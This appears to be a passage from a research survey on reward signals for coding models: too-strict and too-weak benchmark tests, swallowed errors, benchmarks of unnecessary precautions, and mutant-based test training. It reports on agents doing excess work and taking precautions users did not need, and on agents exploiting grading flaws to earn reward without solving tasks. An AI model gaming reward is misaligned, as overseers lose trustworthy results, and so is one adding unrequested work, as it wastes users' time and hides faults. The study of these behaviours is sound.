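Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems with the tests or the description in 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For one task, they imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that used another name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't request. One set of tests came from a change that fixed three issues, but the task described only one.

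OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if every other task were sound, about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks would have these problems. METR asked maintainers to review 31 patches that had failed the tests and found valid patches for only one of 27 issues. Its sample was small. The two results can also both be right, because most of the solutions a test rejects may be wrong even if it would reject some correct ones.

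OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The audit found some tests that were too strict and others that accepted incomplete solutions. Tests that accepted incomplete solutions were the main problem in 4.1% of tasks according to a review by AI agents, and in 9.4% according to human engineers.

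Training reinforces a mistake when a wrong program passes, and it discourages correct behavior when a correct program fails. Suppose the tests for `last_n` call it with n equal to 0 and -1 and expect an empty list both times, although the request doesn't mention negative numbers. Of eight attempts, five are the buggy one-line version, one returns an empty list for zero but raises an error for negative numbers, and two return an empty list for anything below 1. Only the last two pass, and each gets an advantage of 1.73. The program that raises an error gets -0.58, the same as the five with the bug. A model trained on many such tests could learn to return a harmless-looking value instead of raising an error, which is one way reward can encourage swallowed errors.

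Overly strict tests also reward guessing. If a test requires an unstated name, an attempt passes only if it happens to use that name, perhaps because the model remembers the original project. OpenAI found signs of this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled an unstated parameter from the project's release notes.

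### What stronger tests change

Adding tests can catch more wrong programs but also reject more correct ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports a programming problem for which generated tests cut the share of wrong solutions that passed from 20.28% to 3.00%, but also cut the share of correct solutions that passed from 100% to 80.52%. The researchers considered this acceptable because the problem had many subtleties that the original tests had missed. On other problems, the generated tests rejected correct programs for failing on inputs outside the specification, so the researchers limited how many correct solutions a new set of tests could reject.

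In the most direct experiment, better tests had little effect on the quality of the trained model. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same short Python tasks with two sets of tests. One group of training runs used the original tests from the MBPP benchmark, about three per task, and the other used the much larger set of extra tests in MBPP+. The researchers published their plan in advance and ran each condition with five random seeds.

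The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points by passing programs that contained real bugs. The stronger tests removed this inflation, but the models trained with them were hardly more capable on tasks outside the training set. A small model trained for 400 steps may have had too little time to benefit, and many of the tasks may have produced groups in which every attempt got the same result under both sets of tests. The experiment shows that making the reward much more accurate can leave a model almost unchanged, but it doesn't show that weak tests are harmless for a large model in a long training run.

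### Reward without solving the task

Models sometimes earn the reward for passing tests without doing the task at all, which researchers call reward hacking. *The Verification Horizon* treats it as a special case of a wrong solution passing, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the grading setup instead of making an ordinary mistake that the tests miss.

Du and colleagues recorded three kinds of shortcut before they added defences. One occurred at a rate of 1.9%, another at 2.4% to 19.4%, and the third at 4.6% to 20.5%. An attempt could involve more than one kind, so the rates can't be added together. In about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected, the grading program wrongly inserted the reference solution, so any attempt could pass.

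The faulty grader probably does less damage to training than the shortcuts. If every attempt passes, every advantage is zero, and the task only wastes computing time. But if one attempt in eight passes by taking a shortcut and the others try to solve the task properly and fail, the shortcut's advantage is 2.65, the largest possible in a group of that size. GRPO would give an equally rare correct solution the same weight, so even an uncommon trick can spread quickly.

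### Habits that no test checks

Test-based reward can teach only behaviour that affects test results, but the effect can be indirect. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the share of attempts in which the agent reread a file after editing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1%. The agent also looked at an average of 6.9 files before its first edit, up from 3.5. No test required either habit. Both presumably became more common because careful attempts passed more often.

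The agent improved much less at recovering from errors. Among attempts in which a command failed, the share that still solved the task rose from 63.9% to 66.8%.

An agent that habitually rereads its code could notice that `last_n` mishandles zero, but it would be rewarded for noticing only if the tests included that case. One way to get better tests might be to train models to write them.

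## Swallowed errors and unnecessary checks

Rereading a file after editing it takes little effort and sometimes catches a bug, but other cautious habits do more harm than good. A model may write code that catches every possible error, invents default values, or checks for states that cannot occur. An agent may also repeat tests that have already passed, back up files that version control protects, or verify things nobody asked about.

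Researchers have measured extra work much better than extra code, even though extra work mostly wastes time and money, while extra code stays in the project and can hide faults for years.

### A lookup that returns zero

Suppose a shop's staff can refund all or part of an order. Before paying, the program looks up how much it has already refunded, so that it never returns more than the customer spent. A model writes the lookup like this:

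```python
def refunded_so_far(db, order_id):
    try:
        row = db.fetch_one(
            "SELECT refunded FROM orders WHERE id = ?", [order_id])
        return row["refunded"]
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

The `except Exception` handler catches almost any error in the lines above it, and the function then returns 0. Zero is also the right answer for most orders, so the calling code can't distinguish an order with no refunds from a failed lookup.

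Say a customer paid £80, got all of it back, and asks for a refund again while the database is slow. The lookup times out, the handler catches the error and returns 0, and the program pays another £80. Without the handler, the error would stop the refund and the clerk would try again a minute later.

| What went wrong | With the handler | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The lookup times out | The shop may pay the same refund twice | The refund stops and the clerk tries again |
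| The column is really called `refund_total` | Every lookup returns 0 | The first lookup fails, probably before release |
| The order number does not exist | The function returns 0, as if the order were real | The error exposes the wrong number |

The misspelled column is the worst of these because the fault is permanent. It also gets past a weak test, such as one that uses an order with no refunds. The expected answer is 0, and the function returns 0 even though it failed to read the database.

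Deleting the handler therefore makes this function more defensive, because it then fails visibly. A handler would be useful further up, in the code that runs the refund page, where it can show the clerk that the payment did not go through and log the error for a programmer. That handler should catch only specific failures, such as a lost connection, so that a misspelled column name still causes a crash.

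Human programmers make this mistake too. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a test task built from a real fault in dynaconf, a Python library that loads a program's settings. The loader treated every `ImportError` as a sign that the settings module was missing, and tried to load the settings by file name instead. If the module existed but had a fault, such as a circular import (two files that each need the other to load first), the loader hid that fault. The fix mainly replaces `ImportError` with the narrower `ModuleNotFoundError`.

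An unnecessary check usually does less harm than a broad handler, but it can hide bugs in the same way. Suppose the code that calls `last_n` always passes a list, and a model adds a line that returns an empty list when `items` is `None`. If someone later breaks the calling code so that it passes `None`, customers see an empty order history and no error. Anyone who reads the check will also reasonably conclude that `None` is possible and may add more checks like it.

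Added checks can also break behaviour that was correct, as with the type check in Sivapiran's thesis that rejected tuples the simpler program handled.

### Does reinforcement learning cause it?

Andrej Karpathy (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI, blamed training in an October post on X. He wrote that he didn't know what laboratories were doing to models during reinforcement learning, but that the models were "mortally terrified of exceptions", however unlikely. A companion post mocked the way an agent divides one number by another, and one reply pointed out that the function he showed would still fail on complex numbers.

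Karpathy offered no data for this conjecture, and he began by conceding that he was guessing about the cause. But it is easy to construct an example of how it could happen. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at `refunded_so_far` and gets the column name wrong in all of them, and three of the attempts have the broad handler. If the only test uses an order with no refunds, those three pass and the other five crash. GRPO then makes the handler more likely, although none of the programs works.

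A second test, using an order with an earlier refund of £30, would make all eight attempts fail. Training would then stop rewarding the handler, but the model would also have nothing to learn from. A test that cuts off the database and requires an exception would penalise the handler directly. The conjecture therefore applies to tests that mainly check whether a program keeps running, and not necessarily to test-based reward in general.

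Other stages of training could produce the same habit. Public code contains many broad exception handlers that a model could imitate. In preference optimisation, a judge who skims two programs may favour the one that looks more robust.

A developer could separate these explanations by having one model answer the same requests before and after test-based training, then counting the broad exception handlers in each set of programs. The closest comparison so far is the training run by Du and colleagues, in which the agent became much more likely to reread files after editing them. Test-based reward can evidently make an agent more cautious in at least one respect, but rereading a file is harmless, and the result doesn't include a count of exception handlers.

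The timing loosely fits the conjecture. The small models from 2024 that Li and colleagues tested mostly wrote too few conditions, and a year later Karpathy was complaining about too many. But newer models also differ in size, data and preference training, so the timing doesn't establish that reinforcement learning caused the change.

### Instructions against swallowed errors

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide to a coding model from February 2026, recommends a starting prompt that forbids broad `try`/`catch` blocks, silent defaults and "success-shaped fallbacks" (substitute values that make a failure look like a success). Under this rule, the model should pass errors on or make them visible. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* contains the same rule.

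Another line in the prompt tells the model that code returning early on invalid input should log the problem or notify someone in the project's usual way. This is weaker protection, because a log entry in `refunded_so_far` would help a programmer find the fault later but wouldn't stop the shop from paying the refund twice.

The prompt also asks the model to follow the project's existing patterns, which conflicts with the instruction against swallowing errors if the project already swallows them. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, telling agents to match a project's style increased the effect of nearby insecure code. An agent working in a shop program full of functions like `refunded_so_far` would have to decide which of OpenAI's instructions takes priority.

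OpenAI tuned this prompt against internal tests of correctness, completeness and code quality, among other things, but the guide includes no figure for the error-handling rule's effect. A company probably adds such a rule because its models mishandle errors often enough to matter, but the rule isn't evidence of why they do it.

Anthropic's prompting guidance includes a section on "Overeagerness", which Luo and colleagues cite as documentation of related behaviour in coding agents.

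### Tasks that differ in one fact

Unnecessary checks are hard to count because whether a check is needed depends on the project. To address this, Luo and colleagues' ParanoiaEval benchmark gives agents the same task twice, with one fact changed.

In one task, the agent must replace an old way of counting the 1s in a binary number with Python's newer `int.bit_count()`. In the first version of the project, every supported environment has Python 3.10 or later, which includes the new method. The second version has a note that another tool copies the file and still runs on Python 3.8, which lacks the method. A fallback for older Python releases makes sense only in the second version.

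The benchmark has 200 such pairs, drawn from 50 open-source Python and Go projects. The researchers derived the situations from 18,922 records of developers using coding agents. Through automatic screening and expert review, they found 5,574 stretches where the agent took more precautions than the evidence supported, and they grouped these into 44 recurring situations.

The deciding fact was always a statement about the world, such as "this is the final version", and never an instruction, such as "do not add checks", so an agent has to work out what the fact implies.

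Eight models attempted both versions of every task three times, for a total of 9,600 runs. One of the eight, GPT-5.6 Sol, also judged whether each run contained a precaution that the deciding fact makes unnecessary. It agreed with human experts on 96.5% of the 200 runs they had labelled. When Claude Sonnet 5, another of the eight, judged 3,200 of the runs again, each model's rate of unnecessary precautions changed by at most 2.5 percentage points.

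Even when the deciding fact was present, agents took the unnecessary precaution in 11.2% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and up to 58.7% for Claude Opus 5. Averaged over all the models, the fact lowered the rate of taking the precaution from 48.4% to 24.2%. Sonnet 4.6's rate was low partly because it took few precautions in general, doing so in only 30.0% of runs even without the fact.

The response depended heavily on the kind of fact:

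| What the deciding fact establishes | Precaution taken without the fact | Precaution taken with the fact |
|---|---|---|
| The failure cannot happen | 39.2% | 30.2% |
| Someone or something else deals with it | 21.8% | 20.9% |
| The user wants only a certain amount of checking or work | 78.5% | 26.4% |
| The user has accepted the risk | 54.0% | 19.3% |

Agents mostly respected limits and decisions, but they took nearly as many precautions against impossible failures as against possible ones. Their precautions also showed no detectable difference when something else already handled the risk, such as an automatic system that tests every change.

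The location of the facts may explain part of this. Limits and decisions appeared in the user's instruction, which every agent reads, while facts of the other two kinds were mostly in the project's files. An agent may have overlooked the supported Python versions, or it may have read them and added the fallback anyway. Luo and colleagues point out that telling these explanations apart would require putting the same fact in both places.

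In one pair of runs, setting a limit led to a more useful answer. Both prompts asked GPT-5.6 Terra whether the tests pass. When the prompt also said that running one particular test file was all that was needed, the model ran it once and reported 69 passes after about ten seconds. Without that sentence, it ran the project's whole test suite, which took 45 seconds and ended in 86 errors because the environment lacked an optional package that some tests need. The longer run was not a mistake, since nobody had set a limit.

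Across the eight models, completing more tasks wasn't associated with taking fewer unnecessary precautions, though eight models are too few to establish a trend in either direction. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 completed 97.6% and 95.8% of tasks, but their rates of unnecessary precautions were 21.0% and 58.7%. Of the runs with an unnecessary precaution, 92.7% still passed the task's tests, so a benchmark that only runs tests would miss nearly all of them.

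These figures combine over-defence in the code with over-defence in the agent's work. At least 24 of the 200 pairs concern broad exception handling, silent defaults or needless checks on values, but Luo and colleagues did not report separate results for them. The nearest figure is the 30.2% for failures that cannot happen, but that group also includes unneeded backups and file comparisons. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how often current models swallow errors.

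### What developers made of it

Luo and colleagues also asked 20 developers, each with at least five years of professional experience, to rate 800 runs in which the agent had completed the task correctly. Half of the runs contained an unnecessary precaution. The developers didn't know which model had produced a run or how the judge had labelled it.

Runs with an unnecessary precaution averaged 2.58 on a five-point satisfaction scale, while runs without one averaged 3.85. Developers would have accepted the output unchanged in 38% of the first group and 78% of the second. Small precautions, such as one quick extra test run, scored 3.05, while larger ones, such as a new file or a fallback with several lines of code, scored 2.20.

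The developers could see in each record the fact that determined whether the extra work was needed, and they used a scale with instructions to consider running time, maintenance and needed corrections. The result shows how experienced people react when they can see that the extra work was pointless. In ordinary use, they might not notice it or might welcome the caution.

### Why rewarding success leaves the habit alone

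Much of the same team then asked why training doesn't remove the extra work. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, studied simple tasks such as running a named test once and reporting the result. Once the test has passed, the agent can submit its answer immediately or run the test again first. Both routes complete the task, so both earn the same reward. The researchers call such a moment a silent fork.

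To see why reward has no effect there, let p be the probability that the agent submits immediately, and let c be the chance of success, which is the same either way. The expected reward is:

$$
p\,c + (1-p)\,c = c
$$

The p has disappeared. Changing how often the agent submits immediately doesn't change its expected reward, so training has no reason to move p up or down. The general proof has the same shape. Let π(a | s) be the probability of action a in situation s, and Q(s, a) the reward the agent can expect after taking that action. The contribution of this situation to the training update is:

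$$
\sum_a \nabla \pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a) \;=\; c\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a\mid s) \;=\; c\,\nabla 1 \;=\; 0
$$

Here ∇ means the change caused by a small adjustment to the model's parameters. Since Q equals c for every action, c moves outside the sum. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum doesn't change.

Methods that try to identify the decisive steps in a run also fail here. They score a step by how much it changes the chance of success, and at a silent fork no action changes that chance.

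The proof complicates Karpathy's conjecture, because rewarding success neither teaches nor removes the habit of rerunning tests at these forks. The habit could still grow during training, since the same parameters control the agent's behaviour everywhere. If running more tests helps on hard tasks, the agent may also do it on easy ones. A broad exception handler, by contrast, can change whether a program passes, and reward can then directly encourage or discourage its use.

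Like a repeated test, an unnecessary check that never runs does not change which tests the program passes, so test-based reward would not remove it. The check for `None` in `last_n` is an example.

### How silent are the forks?

Luo and colleagues looked for silent forks in the successful runs of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. A rule-based program replayed each run and marked the first action that went beyond the task. At 316 of the 317 forks they used, neither the agent's action nor the alternative that involved less work changed the project's files. In 310 cases, the agent was running tests. Overall, runs with extra work succeeded 97.8% of the time and other runs 96.5%.

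This is good evidence that the extra work rarely affects success, but the proof assumes it never does, which is too strong. The forks came only from runs that succeeded. On some of the test tasks, the same model ran the full test suite between two and seventeen times and then failed, usually because it had written a configuration file into a project it was supposed to leave unchanged. Where extra work can cause failure, rewarding success would slightly discourage it.

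The 316 forks also show that this work has little to do with the code an agent writes. The actions at these forks are test runs, checks and submissions, and rarely edits. An agent could learn never to repeat a test and still write `except Exception: return 0` in every function.

### Penalising the whole run

Luo and colleagues trained the small model with GRPO for 12 rounds, rewarding a run only if it succeeded and contained no unnecessary action. The model's behaviour did not improve. On tasks where the user set no limit on checking, 59.4% of runs had excessive work before training and 64.6% did afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance.

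A run earns this reward only if the agent acts economically at every fork. With m forks and a probability p of acting economically at each, the chance of a fully economical run is ρ = pᵐ. GRPO learns only when the attempts in a group earn different rewards, and for a group of G successful attempts the chance of that is:

$$
1 - (1-\rho)^G - \rho^G
$$

The two subtracted terms are the chances that no attempt earns the reward and that every attempt does. With six attempts and p equal to 0.5, about 97% of groups are informative for one fork, 55% for three, and 9% for six. But 12 samples from the same model at a single fork would almost certainly include an economical action.

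In the experiment, all runs in a group earned the same reward in 71% of groups on tasks without a stated limit, and in 74% of groups across all tasks. On the tasks without a stated limit, 56% of groups had no run that was economical throughout. Among groups whose typical run had at most four commands, 26% had no economical run, compared with 67% to 85% of groups with longer runs. But when the researchers went back to the 317 individual forks and sampled 12 alternatives at each, they found an acceptable action at 264 of them.

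This penalty was as severe as possible because the agent lost its entire reward for a single extra test run. Subtracting a small amount for each unnecessary action would have given different rewards to a run with one such action and a run with five, so many of the uninformative groups would have become informative. The experiment is therefore evidence against an all-or-nothing penalty, but it provides little evidence about a graded one.

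### Pairs on both sides of enough

Luo and colleagues' alternative, ForkDPO, trains on the forks themselves. At the first unnecessary action in a successful run, they sample other actions from the same point and keep the first that does exactly what the task still needs, which is to submit if the required tests have run and otherwise to run the required test once. Training with DPO then makes this action more likely than the one the agent took.

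Pairs like these always rank doing less above doing more, so a model could learn from them to skip necessary tests. To counter this, the researchers added pairs that rank running a test above submitting without it, at the point where an economical run performs its first required test. Xu and colleagues had the same problem with security fixes and solved it in much the same way.

An earlier, smaller experiment shows why both kinds of pair are needed. After training on 55 pairs against extra work alone, the model submitted without the required test in up to 11.9% of runs, and its completion rate on the kind of task it had trained on fell from 99.0% to 69.8%. Adding 44 pairs against skipped tests restored completion to 99.0%, but unnecessary actions on those tasks fell from 29.2% to only 21.9%, compared with 6.2% after training on the first kind alone. The two runs used different training settings,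 so the pairs may not account for the whole difference.

The main experiment used 488 pairs and tested the model on 48 tasks from four projects that it had not seen in training. These are the results when the user set no limit:

| Model | Any excessive work | Ran the full test suite | Other excessive work only | Typical run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.3% | 53.6% | 16.7% | 143 s |
| DPO on pairs from random steps | 67.7% | 53.1% | 14.6% | 128 s |
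| ForkDPO | 58.9% | 52.6% | 6.3% | 90 s |
| GRPO, round 0 | 59.4% | 54.2% | 5.2% | 123 s |
| GRPO, round 12 | 64.6% | 53.1% | 11.5% | 117 s |

ForkDPO lowered the rate of excessive work by 11.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for the same training at randomly chosen steps. Almost all of the improvement came from fewer repeated tests and extra checks.

The GRPO figure for round 0 should describe the same untrained model as the first row, yet it is 10.9 points lower, nearly as large as the 11.4-point difference ForkDPO made. The GRPO rows are noisier because the researchers ran half as many attempts per task, but the untrained model's rate of other excessive work at round 0, 5.2%, was already below ForkDPO's 6.3%. Until someone repeats the comparison, ForkDPO's improvement is best read as a promising sign.

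Full-suite runs hardly changed under any method, and the wording of the tasks is a likely reason. For tasks with a single test run, the version without a limit omits the name of the test and asks the agent to "see whether the tests pass now". Running all the tests is a natural response, but the researchers' rules count it as excessive. These tasks make up 26 of the 48 (54%), and the original model ran the full suite in almost exactly that share of runs. The agent may have understood the request differently from the people who wrote the rules, and more training at forks would not supply the missing test name.

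ForkDPO made results slightly worse when the user did set a limit. Completion fell from 97.1% to 93.2%, the agent skipped the required test in 1.6% of runs, and edits beyond the request rose from 7 runs to 14. On a few separate tasks, the trained model added no unnecessary protective code, but neither did the original model, so those tasks can't show whether ForkDPO would reduce the habit.

Stating the limit reduced excessive work more than any of the training did. Luo and colleagues also ran four much stronger agents on the 48 tasks. Without a limit, the agents did excessive work in 64.0% to 97.9% of runs, much of it by running the full test suite. When the instruction specified which test to run and how often, the rates fell to between 2.6% and 21.4%, although the rules for those tasks were stricter. For Claude Opus 5.5, the rate fell from 78.5% to 5.7%.

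## Training models to find faults in code

Telling a coding agent how much testing a task needs saves time but doesn't improve the tests. Agents often write tests that their own faulty code passes, and several groups have tried to correct this through training.

### Why a model approves its own mistakes

Suppose an agent has to fix `last_n` and also writes a test for its fix. If it wrongly believes that `items[-0:]` is empty, it may leave the slice alone and write a test that expects an empty list for zero. Running the test exposes the mistake, because Python returns the whole list. But if the agent misreads the request and thinks the last orders should come newest first, it reverses the list in both the code and the test's expected result, and the test passes. An agent that never thinks of zero will neither handle it nor test it.

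Running a test corrects a model's errors about what code does, but not about what the code should do. The test may not correct even the first kind of error if the model copies its code's output into the test as the expected answer.

In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that self-checking did little to help a coding agent. They ran Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open model, as an agent on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. After each patch, they prompted the agent to audit its work by assuming the patch was wrong, working out the correct behaviour from the issue alone, and trying inputs such as empty collections, zero and values just past a boundary. The agent did up to three audits per issue and changed no code in 78% to 85% of them. With audits it resolved 184 issues, compared with 189 for a single attempt without them, and took more than four times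 as many steps.

Varying the instructions at the start was more productive. The researchers ran every issue under eight different working methods, such as writing tests first or finding the root cause before editing. For one of these, defensive programming, they told the agent to fix the reported bug, try missing, extreme and malformed inputs, decide on the right response to each, and put any checks at the entry point. They also warned it that a check rejecting a valid case is a new bug.

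At least one of the eight runs produced a correct patch for 305 issues (61.0%), compared with about 48% for eight attempts under an ordinary prompt. Mohsin and colleagues give no separate score for the defensive instruction, so the experiment doesn't show whether it helped more than the other seven instructions. To reach 61% in practice, a developer would also have to identify the correct patch among the eight attempts.

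### Running the test with and without the patch

One way to choose a patch is to run the agent's test twice, with and without the patch. A test that passes both times doesn't detect the bug. Mohsin and colleagues gave the patch a score of 0 in that case and stopped looking for a fix in that part of the code. If the test failed without the patch and passed with it, the patch scored 1.0, or 1.2 if the project's existing tests also passed and the new test ran the changed lines. A score of at least 1.0 ended the search.

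With this method the agent resolved 264 of the 500 issues, compared with 234 when it made eight independent attempts, and it took less than half as many steps. When the researchers dropped the run without the patch, the total fell to 237.

The second run catches tests that check nothing, but it doesn't catch a misreading shared by the test and the code. The test that wrongly expects the newest order first would fail on the old code and pass on the new code, just as a good test would.

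### Fine-tuning on weighted examples

Mohsin and colleagues next tried to train these habits into the model. They kept 270 issues for evaluation and collected 5,061 examples of the agent's work on the other 230. In supervised fine-tuning, each example counted in proportion to a weight:

$$
w = w_{\text{tier}}\,(1+\tilde{\nu})\left(1+0.5\left[1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{\text{steps}}{120}\right)\right]\right)
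$$

The first factor is 1.0 for a patch that passed the benchmark's tests and that the search also selected or scored highly. It falls to 0.6, 0.25 or 0 as the evidence weakens. The second factor increases with the solution's novelty, ν̃, and the third is larger for short runs. A top-tier run with a novelty of 0.6 that took 60 steps has a weight of 1.0 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 2.0. Only the top tier requires a patch to pass the benchmark's tests, so some of the examples contain wrong repairs.

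Fine-tuning raised pass@1 on the held-out issues from 31.9% to 35.2%, or from 86 solved issues to 95. A model trained on the same material with equal weights solved 91, so the weighting accounts for about four of the additional issues, a difference that could be due to chance.

The agent's tests hardly improved after fine-tuning. The median test still contained no assertions, which are lines that state what a result must be. Such a test can fail only if the code crashes or the test signals a problem in some other way.

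### Mutants as a training signal

The researchers used reinforcement learning to improve the tests. In each attempt, the agent writes a patch and a test, and the training program makes mutants, which are altered copies of the patch. It makes some with fixed edits, such as moving a boundary, and a separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the others. The program discards any mutant that passes the benchmark's own tests, since that mutant may not be wrong. It then adds the failed patches from the agent's other attempts at the same issue. The agent is rewarded when its test detects the remaining mutants and failed patches.

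Suppose the agent repairs `last_n` with the obvious fix, which handles zero but returns too little when n is larger than the list. These are the results for a list of a, b and c:

| Version | n = 0 | n = 2 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required result | nothing | b, c | a, b, c |
| Patch: `items[len(items) - n:]` | nothing | b, c | b, c |
| Mutant 1: `items[-n:]` | a, b, c | b, c | a, b, c |
| Mutant 2: `items[:n]` | nothing | a, b | a, b, c |
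| Mutant 3: `items[len(items) - n + 1:]` | nothing | c | c |
| Mutant 4: `items[abs(len(items) - n):]` | nothing | b, c | c |

A test with assertions for 0 and 2 detects the first three mutants but misses the fourth. It also accepts the patch, which is wrong. The verification part of the reward is:

$$
\text{VERIF} = \frac{\text{mutants detected}}{\text{mutants scored}} + 0.5\,[\text{all detected}] + h
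$$

The bracket is 1 if the test detects every mutant and 0 otherwise. The last term, h, is -0.5 if the test accepts a wrong patch, -0.25 if it rejects a correct one, and 0 otherwise. This test therefore scores 0.75 - 0.5 = 0.25. With an added assertion for n = 5, it would detect all four mutants and reject the patch, raising its score to 1.5.

During training, the agent sees the mutants that its test missed and can revise its work up to three times. Mutant 4 would reveal that the test never includes a value larger than the list, and the improved test would then expose the same fault in the agent's own patch.

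Only a failed assertion counts as detection. If a crash also counted, the agent could earn reward without stating the right answer when a mutant stops the program. When crashes did count, pass@1 fell from 43.0% to 39.6%.

The full reward also covers the patch and the way the agent worked:

$$
R = 3.0\,\text{CORRECT} + 1.0\,\text{VERIF} + 0.4\,\text{EDIT} + 0.2\,\text{PROCESS}
$$

CORRECT is 1 if the patch passes the benchmark's tests and 0 if it doesn't. EDIT, which rewards editing a plausible place, and PROCESS, which rewards reproducing the bug first, both lie between 0 and 1. An incorrect patch can therefore score at most 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.1. A correct patch scores at least 2.75, even if its test detects nothing and wrongly rejects the patch, so a wrong patch with an excellent test never scores higher than a correct one. With a lower weight on correctness, the tests became slightly more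 precise but pass@1 fell to 38.9%.

Mohsin and colleagues note that this ordering doesn't guarantee that training discourages every wrong patch. Under GRPO, if all six attempts at an issue are wrong but one has a much better test, that attempt gets a positive advantage, and training makes both its test and its faulty patch more likely. But the model does learn something about testing from these attempts, and with a pass-or-fail reward it would learn nothing from them.

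### Credit for single assertions

Ordinary GRPO rewards a useless assertion in a successful attempt as much as a good one. Mohsin and colleagues add a bonus for assertions that detect mutants. Each detected mutant is worth one unit, adjusted for its type of fault, and this is divided equally among the assertions that detect it.

In the `last_n` example, only the assertion for 0 detects mutant 1, only the one for 2 detects mutant 2, and only the one for 5 detects mutant 4. The assertions for 2 and 5 both detect mutant 3, so each gets half a unit for it. If all faults have the same weight, the three assertions receive 1, 1.5 and 1.5 units, or 25%, 37.5% and 37.5% of the credit. A second assertion for 2 would take most of its credit from the first, so repeating an assertion adds little to the total for both.

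The advantage of token t then becomes:

$$
A_t = A + \beta\,G\,\max(A,0)\,s_t
$$

A is the ordinary advantage of the whole attempt, β sets the size of the bonus, and s_t is the share of credit earned by the assertion that contains the token. G is 1 if the patch is correct or the test detects every mutant, and 0 otherwise. Tokens outside assertions have an s_t of 0 and keep the ordinary advantage.

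When the researchers shuffled the credit among assertions but kept the total the same, 31.5% of the patches that the agent's tests accepted were correct, compared with 41.7% when the credit went to the right assertions.

An assertion keeps all of this credit even if it also rejects correct programs, such as a version of `last_n` that raises an error for a negative n. In a variant that penalized assertions for rejecting correct programs, the tests accepted 84% of correct alternative patches instead of 78%, and pass@1 rose slightly, to 43.3%. The main results don't include this penalty.

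### What the training achieved

These are the results for the 270 held-out issues. The last three rows describe the agent's tests, which were used to judge a fixed collection of correct and incorrect patches.

| Measure | Original | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at the first attempt (pass@1) | 31.9% | 35.2% | 43.0% |
| Correct patch among eight attempts | 46.7% | 51.1% | 60.7% |
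| Agent selected a correct patch from the eight | 33.5% | 38.5% | 50.5% |
| Wrong patches rejected | 70.0% | 73.0% | 87.4% |
| Correct patches accepted | 68.0% | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Accepted patches that were correct (precision) | 23.5% | 26.8% | 41.7% |

Even after training, most of the patches that the tests accepted were wrong, although the tests rejected 87.4% of wrong patches. This is because the figures imply that only about one patch in ten in the collection was correct. Out of 1,000 patches, the tests would accept about 80 of the 100 correct ones and 113 of the 900 wrong ones. If a higher proportion of the collection were correct, a much larger share of the patches accepted by the same tests would be correct.

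The ordinary reward for correct patches explains more than half of the gain in pass@1 from reinforcement learning. Training with that reward alone raised pass@1 to 39.6%, but precision to only 28.5%. Adding the mutant score raised pass@1 to 40.7% and precision to 38.4%, and adding credit for single assertions raised them to 43.0% and 41.7%. The mutants therefore mainly improved the tests, and their contribution to pass@1 was about nine issues out of 270. The better tests were useful even with the original model's patches, where they raised the share of resolved issues from 31.9% to 36.5%.

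The model learned more from difficult mutants than from easy ones. When trained only on mutants made by fixed edits, it learned to detect every mutant on the training issues but caught only 66% of fresh ones. When mutants from Claude Opus 4.8 were added, it fully succeeded on 88% of training issues and caught 85% of fresh mutants.

The gains also carried over to other projects. On the 90 held-out issues from projects excluded from training, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 32.2% to 40.0%. On SWE-PolyBench, another set of repository tasks, the score rose from 20.4% for the original model to 24.2% after fine-tuning and 31.8% after reinforcement learning. On SWE-Bench Pro, the scores at the same stages were 2.3%, 15.7% and 20.2%. Part of the increase from 2.3% to 15.7% may reflect fewer formatting errors and fewer runs that exceeded the model's context, since these problems affected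 39.4% of the original model's runs and 25.7% after fine-tuning. On DeepSWE, the hardest set, the model solved no tasks at any stage, although its tests became more precise.

The tests were weaker on faults unlike those in training. They rejected 91% of mutants made with kinds of edit seen in training, 84% of those made with new kinds, and 79% of those from a model excluded from training. They rejected 74% of mistaken repairs by independent systems, and this figure is the best guide to how they would do in ordinary use.

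Mohsin and colleagues also caution that detecting every mutant doesn't prove a patch correct. If a fixed test detects M independently chosen mutants and misses none, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar mutants that it would miss is:

$$
1 - 0.05^{1/M}
$$

For the eight mutants that training generated per patch, the bound is 31%, and it holds only if the agent didn't revise the test after seeing them. It doesn't cover other kinds of fault. The researchers also note that they had used all 270 evaluation issues in the earlier search experiments, that the model may have seen these public projects in pretraining, and that "correct" means only that a patch passes the benchmark's tests.

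### Training a program writer and a test writer together

A model produces many wrong programs during training, and several methods use these instead of mutants to train a test writer. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CURE, in which a single model writes both programs and tests. It writes 16 of each for every task, and existing tests label each program as right or wrong.

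If a generated test passes all the correct programs, CURE gives it one point for each wrong program it fails. If the test fails any correct program, it loses one point for each wrong program it passes. Rewarding tests only for passing the correct programs would favour tests that pass every program.

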